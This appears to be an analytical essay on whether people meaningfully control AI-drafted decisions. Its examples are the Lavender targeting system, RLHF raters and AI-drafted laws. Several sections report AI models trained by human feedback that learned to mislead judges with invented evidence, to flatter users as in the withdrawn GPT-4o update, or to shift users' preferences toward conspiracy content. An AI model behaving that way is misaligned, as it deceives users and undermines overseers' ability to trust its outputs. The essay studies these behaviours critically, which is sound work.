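| The army has used software that ranks people by their likeness to known militants | Footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by an intelligence commander, which Israeli media covered at the time | Denies using AI that identifies militants |
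| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Says the database is not a list of people eligible for attack |
| A sample check found it 90 per cent accurate | Unnamed officers | Gave the Guardian no figure |
| Officers did not have to check its reasons | Unnamed officers | Says analysts must examine each target |
| Approval took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer, describing his own work | Gave the Guardian no figure |

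The lecture is the strongest public evidence. The commander said that the army ranked the results, set a threshold, and had used the system in Gaza in May 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, unless the army had stopped using that system or means something narrower by "identify". But he gave the lecture before the war, so it is not evidence of how officers used Lavender during the war. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

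Nobody disputes that the army had such a tool. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged targets. The dispute is about how much officers relied on it, which the army's directives cannot settle because they show only what analysts were supposed to do. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems.

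If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the number could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. Lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate. The figure also depends on who counts as a member of Hamas, which the officers found unclear. The army did not necessarily attack everyone it had marked.

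The length of the list could explain the reported speed. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took a working day, 50 analysts would need 740 working days. In a 2021 book written under a pen name, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had already called people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

### Tracking and tracing

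Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define meaningful human control by two conditions, tracking and tracing. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A process responds to reasons if a person acting through it would usually recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. This condition may not be met when someone with agoraphobia sees an injured person in the street, because they may recognise the reason to help but be unable to go outside. The process is a person's own if they accept that they affect the world through it and that others may hold them to account. For example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the outcome.

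Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the theory to people who act through machines. When an officer chooses targets with software, the process behind the action includes the officer, the software and the screen that connects them. That whole process has to respond to reasons.

This is the tracking condition. It borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires a belief to follow the facts. Suppose software reports whether there are children in a building. To track this fact, it must meet two requirements:

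- If there were no children in the building, it would not report any.
- If there were children in the building, it would report them.

The system must also track the relevant human reasons, so that it would change course if the people in charge had good reason to call off an attack. A system can produce good results for a while without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that follows a phone instead of its owner has a similar fault. B. told +972 Magazine that if a militant gave his phone to his son or brother, the army could bomb the relative at home.

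The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present when the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible for the crash because he decided to drink.

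One person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group has only part of the understanding that tracing requires, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

Legal tests of human involvement mostly concern the reviewer's powers and information. Tracking and tracing cover everyone from the programmer to the commander. The reasons that a system tracks can belong to any of them, and they don't have to be good reasons. A commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, has meaningful control over it, and that control is part of why she is guilty of the attack.

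### An officer who takes seconds and one who investigates

Suppose the unnamed officers' account is accurate and an officer spends 20 seconds checking that each person Lavender selected is a man. The mistakes the officers described mostly involved people such as police and civil defence workers, or the sons and brothers of militants. If only one in ten of the people selected by mistake were women, the check would raise the share of correct targets from 90 to about 91 per cent. If half were women, the share would rise to about 95 per cent. Software that could tell a man's voice from a woman's might improve accuracy as much as the officer does.

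Whether the officer and the software together meet the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. If the army wanted to attack many junior militants quickly and accepted that one target in ten would be wrong, the arrangement tracked the army's reasons quite well. When the army wanted more targets, it lowered the threshold and got them. However, the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If a man carrying a militant's phone was innocent, that was a decisive reason to spare him, but the arrangement could not respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons a system should track, since that is a moral question.

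The tracing condition can hold even if the officer does not understand Lavender. A commander could satisfy it by understanding the sample results, knowing what they meant for people in Gaza and accepting responsibility for the strikes. But the commanders may have lacked some of the necessary knowledge. A source who had worked with the data scientists told +972 Magazine that they trained Lavender partly on data from civil defence workers, which made it more likely to select civilians. If only the data scientists knew this and only the commanders felt responsible, nobody satisfied the tracing condition.

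Suppose another officer spends a day on each name. She listens to recent calls to find out who is using the phone, looks for signs that the man has left the organisation and checks who else lives in the house. If she rejects a name, it comes off the list. The innocent man with the militant's phone might be spared, because the officer can respond to a fact that the software missed. If she also understands how Lavender selects people and accepts responsibility for approving them, she satisfies the tracing condition herself.

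Extra time would not help the officer if she could read only Lavender's file. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a paper on overseeing AI systems in general, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that if two situations leave the same record, someone who reads only that record cannot reliably tell them apart. The location data from a militant's phone may look the same for several days whether he or his brother is carrying it. If it does, the officer could study the data for eight hours and still not know who had the phone. She would need evidence from outside the record, such as a recording of the person's voice.

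Li and colleagues also show how errors build up over a series of steps. The reported 90 per cent accuracy covers only whether a person belonged to Hamas. Suppose the phone still belonged to that person in 95 per cent of the correct cases, and he was at home at the time of the strike in 95 per cent of those. The strike would then hit the intended person in

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

or 81 per cent of cases. The last two figures are invented, but +972 Magazine did report that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was not there. Li and colleagues recommend placing checks before any irreversible step, which here would mean confirming who is inside shortly before the strike.

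The officer's rejection also has to have an effect. If a superior restored every name she removed, her investigation would protect nobody. Liu and Xu make the same point about medicine, where a doctor has no real authority if a diagnostic system overrules her corrections.

### Control and autonomy without each other

A system can be under meaningful human control even if the person who approves its actions contributes nothing. Suppose a navy fits a ship with a system that shoots down incoming missiles. The navy tests it for years and uses it only where there are no civilian aircraft. The captain understands its limits and accepts responsibility for its use. An officer must press a button before each interception, but he stopped reading the display long ago and presses the button whenever the light comes on. The system's behavior still tracks the navy's reasons, and its actions trace back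 to the captain, but the officer governs neither the system nor his own decisions about when to fire.

Civilian systems can also be under human control without being under their user's control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society has made, and not necessarily an individual driver's interpretation of them. A driver who is late for work may then be unable to make the car exceed the speed limit.

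An approver can also decide autonomously while the system tracks nobody's reasons. Suppose an officer investigates every target carefully, applies values she has held for years, and approves a strike only when she is convinced that the target commands fighters. Unknown to anyone, a database fault has attached the wrong addresses to half of the names. The officer still decides autonomously, but the fault, rather than anyone's reasons, determines where half of the strikes land.

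She seems to govern her decisions but not their effects. Some philosophers might reply that she isn't fully autonomous because she does not know what she is approving, but she has good judgment and self-control, and her values have not changed. Correcting the addresses would give the army control over the strikes without changing how she deliberates. In the navy case, by contrast, teaching the officer to think about each interception might make him more autonomous but could also make the ship less safe, because he would have only seconds to respond to a missile.

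### Whether soldiers are a fair test

Soldiers may be a poor example of people losing autonomy to software. If the army told officers to treat Lavender's selections as orders, the officers were deferring to their superiors as well as to a program. They might have approved a list written by clerks just as quickly. Random assignment isolated the agent's influence in the analysts' experiment, but there is no comparable evidence for Lavender.

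Armies also depend on people carrying out decisions they would not have made themselves. Christman would count a soldier as autonomous if the soldier, on reflection, accepts a life of obedience. A conscript who never chose that life already lacked autonomy before he saw any software.

However, the law does not allow soldiers to obey every order. In 1958 an Israeli military court convicted members of the border police of killing villagers at Kafr Qasim. It held that soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one over which a "black flag" seems to fly. This duty assumes that soldiers under orders keep some of their own judgment. But it applies only when the illegality is obvious. An innocent man's name looks like any other on a list, so an officer with 20 seconds would have no warning that he ought to refuse.

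Soldiers are therefore a poor test of whether people who approve drafts live by their own values, but a better test of whether they can recognise a reason to refuse and act on it, because armies and courts expect at least that of soldiers.

B. gave a reason for deferring to Lavender that was unrelated to orders. He said that everyone in his unit had lost people in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Deferring for this reason can be a form of self-governance, since someone who knows that grief has distorted his judgment may reasonably rely on a rule instead. But B. also told +972 Magazine, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Perhaps it was easier because he felt less responsible for the deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if commanders lose their sense of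 responsibility in this way, a system may not be under meaningful human control, even if the rules clearly make them responsible.

### Whether an approver's reasons must be their own

Neither tracking nor tracing specifies where the approver's reasons should come from. An authenticity condition would require that the system not produce those reasons by illegitimate influence. Fischer and Ravizza's theory already has a similar requirement, that a process resulting from brainwashing, indoctrination or strong nudging does not count as the person's own. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this requirement into tracing, they kept the need to understand the system and one's responsibility for it. They also compare an untraceable system to a brainwashed person, who acts on somebody's reasons but not her own, but their definition does not explicitly exclude an approver whose reasons came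 from the system.

Such influence could make a system appear to track human reasons when the people have adapted to the system. Suppose an officer at first believes that men who left Hamas years ago are not targets. Lavender keeps selecting such men, the officer keeps approving them, and after six months he thinks they are targets. The system now matches his reasons, though it has not improved. If it had kept leaving these men out, he might still think they were not targets, and the system would have matched that view too. An authenticity condition would expose this false agreement.

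The argument is stronger for people who set the standards. Li and colleagues hold that people must authorise an AI system's goals and decide when to revise them, even if software does all the routine checking. Liu and Xu likewise think that people should base those goals on shared ethics rather than let them emerge from an algorithm. But if commanders learned from Lavender's lists who counts as a militant, their approval of its goals would no longer be an independent standard for judging the software.

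The main argument against an authenticity condition is that nobody could apply it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to give engineers and policymakers design requirements, and to make it possible to verify that a system responds to human reasons. An inspector can test whether software confuses a phone with its owner, or ask a commander to explain the software's error rate, but can't easily establish how an officer came to hold his view of former Hamas members. Asking him would probably reveal as little as asking the analysts did. Delegates in Geneva spent hours disputing a handful of words, and a requirement about how officers form their views would give opponents of a treaty another reason to call the standard subjective.

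Military training deliberately changes what recruits value, so a strict authenticity condition might disqualify most soldiers, including those who learned in training to spare civilians. People living near a target would prefer an officer who was trained to show restraint over one whose hatred is authentically his own. Control matters to them mainly because it can prevent wrongful attacks and make clear who is responsible for any that occur.

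These objections apply to testing each officer's values, but not to limiting the software's influence. Before the software proposes anyone, commanders could write down who counts as a target and what evidence they require. Every few months, officers could judge a set of old cases without seeing the software's ratings, and their superiors could compare the results with the written standard. If officers had begun to approve targets whom the standard excluded, the army could retrain them or stop using the software. The comparison would show that their judgment had changed, but not whether the software or six months of war had changed it.

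## Raters whose approval trains the AI

In the imagined case of the officer who came to classify former Hamas members as Lavender did, only the officer changed. When people rate a chatbot's answers, their approval also changes the system, because developers use the ratings to train it. The system may then produce more of whatever raters approve, whether their reasons are good or bad. Unlike a manager's or doctor's approval, a rater's choice doesn't send anything to anyone, but it affects the drafts that other people receive later.

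### How a choice becomes a score

Training on human feedback usually begins with a person who reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second AI system that scores any answer by how much raters would like it. They then train the original system to produce answers that score highly. They use the reward model at this stage because asking a person to judge every answer would take too long and cost too much.

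To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A has the score *rA* and answer B has the score *rB*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*rA* − *rB*))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater picks A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A is one point ahead and 88 per cent if A is two points ahead. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the fitted model scores A about one point higher.

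In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the more general assumption behind this formula, which is that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is how good the option is for them and β is how reliably they pick the better one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more often. With two options and β = 1, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The assumption allows only for random mistakes. Tan and colleagues object that people also make systematic mistakes, which do not cancel out when developers collect more ratings.

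Suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 0.5 in quality, judged by what the raters themselves care about. But A is more confident and better phrased, which makes it more persuasive by 1.0. The raters respond to the sum, so A is ahead by 0.5, and

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

About 62 per cent of raters prefer A, the worse answer. If they had judged on quality alone, only 38 per cent would have preferred it. The reward model is trained only on their choices, so it scores A 0.5 higher than B. Ten thousand more ratings would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the difference in quality.

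Training can then make matters worse. If the reward model adds 0.1 to an answer's score for working out a harder point correctly and 0.3 for sounding more confident, training favours sounding more confident. A rater's choice is good evidence of what she values only if she would have chosen differently had the answer been worse by her own standards. Training a system to win her approval may make her choices depend less on those standards, even if nobody intended this.

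### What people still rate in 2026

Human ratings are now one source of feedback among several. Developers can also reward a model for writing code that passes automatic tests, or for giving a mathematical answer that matches a known solution. AI systems also provide feedback. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions. Developers seldom publish how much weight they give each source, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's training depends on people.

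People still choose the principles that an AI judge applies, and they provide ratings that developers use to check or adjust it. Users also press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers compare new versions of a model by asking people which one they prefer. Ratings matter most for qualities that no automatic test can settle, such as tact or helpfulness. An AI judge that has learned from human choices does not remove the problem of persuasion, because it may also have learned the raters' weakness for confident prose.

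### Training that made wrong answers convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure described above. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

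The researchers compared judgments of each model's output before and after training. They calculated the share of wrong answers accepted using only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
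| Reading | Predicted preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The judges worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for wrong answers where the untrained one had sometimes contradicted itself. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set.

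These figures suggest that a judge's approval can be much weaker evidence of a right answer after training. Suppose half of the answers to the reading questions are right, and judges accept three quarters of the right ones both before and after training. If they accept wrong answers at the rates found in the Chatbot Arena version, an accepted answer would be right 62 per cent of the time before training and 52 per cent afterwards, barely above the 50 per cent for all answers.

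Wen and colleagues used small models that are now long out of date, and judges with more time might have caught more mistakes. For programming, they also had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing simple tests, which judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on. But a further experiment suggests that the imperfect reward led the models to mislead people. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

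The judges in this study wanted correct answers, and the researchers paid them more for correct verdicts. They could therefore approve wrong answers without any change in their values. Biro's doctors similarly wanted safe advice for their patients but missed errors in the drafts. In terms of the theory of autonomy, the judges fell short in competence, and the training exploited that.

### Preferences that the system can change

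A system may also win approval by changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the standard by which a person scores the system's actions depends on the person's state of mind, which those actions can alter. The usual model treats that standard as fixed.

Their simplest example involves Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing the content once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it at 100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the totals over *n* steps are

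- conspiracy content at every step: −100 + 100(*n* − 1)
- leaving him alone: 10*n*

Over two steps, the content scores 0 and leaving Bob alone scores 20. Over three steps, the content scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the gap keeps growing. A system that maximises the total will therefore accept Bob's disapproval once to change him into someone who approves. The original Bob would have scored the same three steps at −300.

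Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but exercise gives her energy, and once she has energy she wants the nudges. Many readers will think the trainer did Diana a favour and the other system wronged Bob. Since the scores are identical, a rule based only on them could not permit one and forbid the other. It would need facts that the scores leave out, such as whether the influence gave the person a truer view of the world or a false one.

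The example shows that a developer could measure Bob's approval perfectly at every moment and still build a system that turned him into someone he would have hated to become. It is deliberately simple, and real people rarely change their minds so completely or so fast. It also does not show how often AI systems influence people this way.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it soon afterwards because users complained that it flattered them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer post, *Expanding on sycophancy*, lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the use of ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward.

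Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Even a useful signal can become harmful when developers give it more weight, and a small shift can be enough. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings make up 20 per cent of the total score, the flattering answer is behind by 0.14. At 40 per cent it is ahead by 0.02, and training begins to favour it.

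Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. According to the news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the users' reactions were favourable. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, so a flattering model will do well in both if people like being flattered.

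Users' later complaints corrected their earlier approval in this case because the flattery was obvious and people compared examples in public. If the model had flattered each user more subtly, there might have been no complaints, since the users in Sharma's study gave above-average ratings even to potentially disempowering conversations.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues give reasons to think this would help with some kinds of influence but not others. Misleading headlines attract clicks today but later erode readers' trust in the website, so counting later reactions would discourage a system from using them. The same applies to flattery that people tire of. But with Bob, a longer view favors the influence, because showing him conspiracy content starts to score higher than leaving him alone only at the third step. A person whom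 a chatbot had gradually made dependent on praise might report high long-term satisfaction.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

People may not give the same rating twice, even without any attempt to persuade them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to judge research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, everyone rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, though nobody had told the researchers it would return.

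On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so chance could explain the rise. There is stronger evidence that individual ratings were unstable. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between rounds. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by more than 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed.

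Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an automated judge to match the first round's ratings and used it to select the AI ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more than that. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the improvement vanished, but the interval also includes a gain of 0.29, so the adjustment may have worked.

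The study does not show that AI changed anyone's standards, because participants may have understood the rating form better the second time or compared the published idea with what they had read in between. Its main lesson for developers is that mixing some old answers in with the new ones lets them tell whether a model has improved or its raters have become more generous. They would still need to find out why the raters had changed before deciding which ratings to trust.

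### Whose endorsement should count

A developer who has ratings from before and after a rater was influenced has to choose between them or find another standard. Suppose Ruth rates a chatbot's answers about savings. At first she prefers answers that name one investment fund and confidently forecast its return. Over several months she reads answers explaining that a fund's past success does little to predict its future performance, and she checks their figures and finds them correct. She now gives confident forecasts lower ratings.

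Colin starts with the view that Ruth ends up with. The chatbot tells him that he has an unusually good eye for the market, and it cites studies that don't exist. After several months he prefers confident forecasts. Ruth has learned something and the chatbot has manipulated Colin, although both have changed their preference.

| Whose endorsement counts | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| The rater before the influence | Training rewards the forecasts she has learned to distrust | Training keeps his sound standard |
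| The rater after the influence | Training rewards what she has learned | Training rewards the invented studies |
| The rater who knows how the influence worked | She probably keeps her new standard | He probably returns to his old one |

The case for relying on earlier endorsement is that the system has not yet had a chance to shape it. This is a strong reason when developers suspect manipulation, but following it means treating all learning as a threat. Which preference counts as earlier also depends on when developers first ask. If they had first asked Bob after he became a conspiracy theorist, his "earlier" preference would require the system to keep him one. Following earlier preferences also doesn't guarantee that a person stays as they were. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet. An AI system that serves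 this ambition encourages him to write, and once he lives as a poet, he hates it.

An advantage of later endorsement is that people usually know more after an experience than before it. A patient who dreaded physiotherapy may be the best judge afterwards of whether it was worth it. But if only the later verdict counts, a system is rewarded for any influence that makes that verdict favourable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard training on human feedback comes close to this, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it could already have influenced them.

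The last option is to ask Christman's question about a rater: would the person reject the influence? Of the three options, only this one gives the right result for both Ruth and Colin, and only if Colin believes what he hears. He may by now be so sure of his eye for the market that he dismisses the evidence. The people who wrote with a biased assistant did not return to their earlier views when researchers told them about the bias.

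To inform Colin properly, someone has to discover that the studies are invented, but anyone who has discovered this can mark the answers wrong without asking what Colin would think. Informed endorsement therefore adds little where the facts settle which answer is better. Developers need it for matters of judgment, such as how bluntly an assistant should criticise a user's novel, where it is much harder to say what full information would be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could ever obtain the preferences of a fully informed and unbiased person. An AI system could predict those preferences, but if it had learned to do so from ordinary ratings, its predictions might repeat the errors in those ratings.

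Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, which allows an influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI system. The original Bob and the tired Diana both object to being influenced, so the rule protects Bob but also stops the system from getting Diana off the sofa. The researchers compared eight such standards and found that each either permitted influence that seems wrong or ruled out too much.

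Comparing earlier and later endorsements would still be useful, because developers could investigate where the difference is large. They could take a small sample of the raters whose preferences had changed most, show them their old ratings and the answers they had read since, and have someone with no stake in the outcome check the facts. This would be too expensive to do for every rating, but checking a sample would have a fair chance of catching the invented studies before the system had persuaded many more people like Colin.

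### Norms in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating preferences as the goal. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and their preferences vary with the situation, the people they are with and the options they have. When a person's preferences conflict or change, they cannot settle which of them an AI system should serve. Tan and colleagues propose settling this by the standards that belong to the system's role.

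They point out that raters often apply such standards already. A rater seldom has a personal stake in whether a stranger gets a good answer about tax. She is judging, for example, whether the reply follows the user's instructions or avoids harm. Her choice is then evidence of how well the reply meets a standard, much as a driving examiner's mark is evidence of how well someone drives rather than how much they pleased the examiner.

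For a general-purpose chatbot, Tan and colleagues sketch the ideal of a good assistant:

- It does not assume that it knows what the user wants, or that a preference from one situation carries over to another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the user to choose well without pretending to know which option is best.
- It respects the user's values and lets them develop, but does not manipulate them.
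- It takes account of other people, and may refuse to help the user harm them.

This approach has a clear advantage in the worked example above. It is hard to justify discounting the raters' liking for a confident tone if the goal is to satisfy preferences. When the goal is honest and accurate advice, a rater can mark a persuasive tone that hides a worse answer as a fault, even if she enjoyed reading it. The norm against manipulation would also forbid what happened to Colin, whichever of his preferences is the real one.

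The researchers' overall ratings were unstable, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the weight these researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity. This is modest evidence that agreed criteria may be a steadier target than a single overall score, at least over a few weeks.

However, norms do not make raters better at noticing violations. Wen's judges were applying a norm when they decided whether answers were correct, and the trained models still misled them. Developers who adopt a norm of honesty also need a way to check it that does not depend on whether an answer seems honest, such as review by experts who have enough time or a search for the studies that an answer cites.

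People may also be worse at stating what they want than at showing it. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between pairs of lotteries 13 times and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only the 13 choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of each person's later choices, compared with 71 per cent for an agent given only the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. When participants had to choose one of the two agents to act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

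The three-point gap is small, and about a quarter of the participants did better with instructions. Ellis and Huang also had an AI system write instructions, and these worked about as well as the choices, so the problem was people's writing more than instructions themselves. Their experiment was about private tastes in risk, and no system was trying to influence the choices. It supports using choices to learn what an uninfluenced person likes, but gives little reason to trust choices that a persuasive system helped produce. Someone's taste in lotteries is also a poor guide to what an assistant owes to everyone it affects.

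### Who approves the norms

The main reply to Tan and colleagues is that someone still has to approve the norms. People can agree that a good assistant does not manipulate and still disagree about whether a reminder to exercise is manipulation. If the people approving the norms have spent years with assistants that praise them constantly, they may have come to think that a good assistant does so. Their approval of a norm would then have the same weakness as a rater's approval of an answer, with more serious consequences, because the norm would govern millions of answers.

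Tan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate standards that nobody could reasonably reject. They don't think a simple majority of raters is enough. If most raters fail to notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on their ratings will go on using it, so it may be better to give more weight to the ratings of the people it targets. Where actual agreement isn't possible, Tan and colleagues suggest relying on what people would agree to. This brings back the difficulty with Colin, because somebody has to work out what that is, and the answer may depend on who does it.

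They partly acknowledge this problem. Near the end of their argument, they write that if AI is to follow standards "we" would collectively endorse, people had better make sure that such a "we" exists. They add that people should find it easier to agree on a few norms than on how to rank every outcome. That is plausible for minimum standards of safety, but less so for political or religious questions, on which people may want assistants to behave in quite different ways. Separate systems could serve these people where little harm to others is at stake.

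The reply shows that norms need human endorsement, but they could still be better than ratings. A rater may have a minute or less for each comparison and never see the combined effect of her choices. People who approve a norm can spend months on it, hear from opponents and test it on hard cases. The written norm also stays the same while their opinions change, so they can later ask whether they have found a better standard or have just become used to the system's behaviour.

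## Laws and company decisions drafted by AI

The people who approve norms for an AI system usually do so as a group. City councils, cabinets and company boards also act as groups, and some now vote on drafts that AI systems have prepared. Each member can understand and accept a draft yet have no say over which draft reaches the group. Whether the group governs itself therefore depends on its procedures as well as its members' judgment.

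### A city ordinance written by ChatGPT

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. After the mayor signed it, Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had introduced it, revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), he gave the chatbot a 289-character instruction and received eight articles with a supporting rationale. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* quotes the instruction, which asked for a law to stop the water department from charging owners to replace stolen meters.

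Rosário had therefore noticed the problem and decided what the law should achieve. ChatGPT added at least one substantive measure, which excused owners from paying their water bill until the department replaced the meter. Rosário liked the idea and kept it, "even though it wasn't mine". ChatGPT reached its length limit before completing the draft, and Rosário did not notice that it was incomplete until the council's legislative drafting section told him. He then went back to the chatbot for more help.

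The Independent reports that Rosário presented the bill to his 35 colleagues without changing it himself or telling them where it came from. Fox News quotes an interview in which he said the council would not even have voted on it if he had told them. The council's president called the episode a "dangerous precedent", though he acknowledged that no law forbade it. The president was less worried about this bill, which dealt with water meters, than about more complex laws that might follow.

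Rosário defended himself by saying that councillors often copy similar laws from other cities, and that ChatGPT does much the same. But a council that copies a law can ask the other city how it worked. The councillors in Porto Alegre could read the bill, but they could not tell how much thought had gone into it. If they assumed that Rosário or his staff had weighed each article, they may have read it less carefully than if they had known a chatbot wrote it. Little was at stake, since few people want to charge victims for a theft.

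### The Emirates' drafting system

The United Arab Emirates has a national plan to use AI to draft new laws and review existing ones, The Decoder reported in 2025. A Cabinet decision of 14 April 2025 gave the programme formal status and set up an office to oversee it, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, which says human lawmakers remain "the sovereign editors". A government white paper also describes AI as an assistant to legislators and leaves people to decide at every critical point, according to *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) by the state news agency WAM.

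In November 2026 the Emirati government was still developing the system. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, hoped to make it available the following year to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists. The system is meant to connect laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. It would also track how officials enforce each law and assess its effects. The software might therefore identify problems as well as draft laws to address them, whereas a councillor identified the problem in Porto Alegre.

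The government wants to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70 per cent. The white paper, as Pinsent Masons summarises it, puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law". These aims are compatible if the software saves time mainly on research. But suppose a law now takes 100 days, including 40 days of human review. A 70 per cent cut would leave 30 days in total, so the review would have to be at least ten days shorter even if the software did everything else instantly.

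In September 2026 the Cabinet approved an adviser made up of 32 AI assistants, which will analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and make recommendations to ministers (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). A minister could then receive an AI-drafted law together with an AI assessment of it. That would save her work, but the assessment would be a weak check if both systems tended to miss the same problems.

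### Agenda-setting power

Whoever chooses the proposal that others approve or reject has agenda-setting power. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this power using votes on local budgets. An official proposes a level of spending, and if voters reject it, spending falls back to an amount set by law. The official wants the largest possible budget, perhaps because, like many school superintendents, he sincerely believes in the service he runs. Only the official may propose a budget, so voters cannot hold out for the one they like best.

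Suppose policies lie along a line, and an approver prefers whichever policy is closer to her ideal, at 0. The status quo is at −4 and the drafter's ideal is at +3.9. If the drafter proposes +3.9, the approver accepts, because it is slightly closer to her ideal than the status quo. She has understood the proposal and nobody has deceived her, but she is better off by only 0.1, while the drafter has obtained exactly what it wanted.

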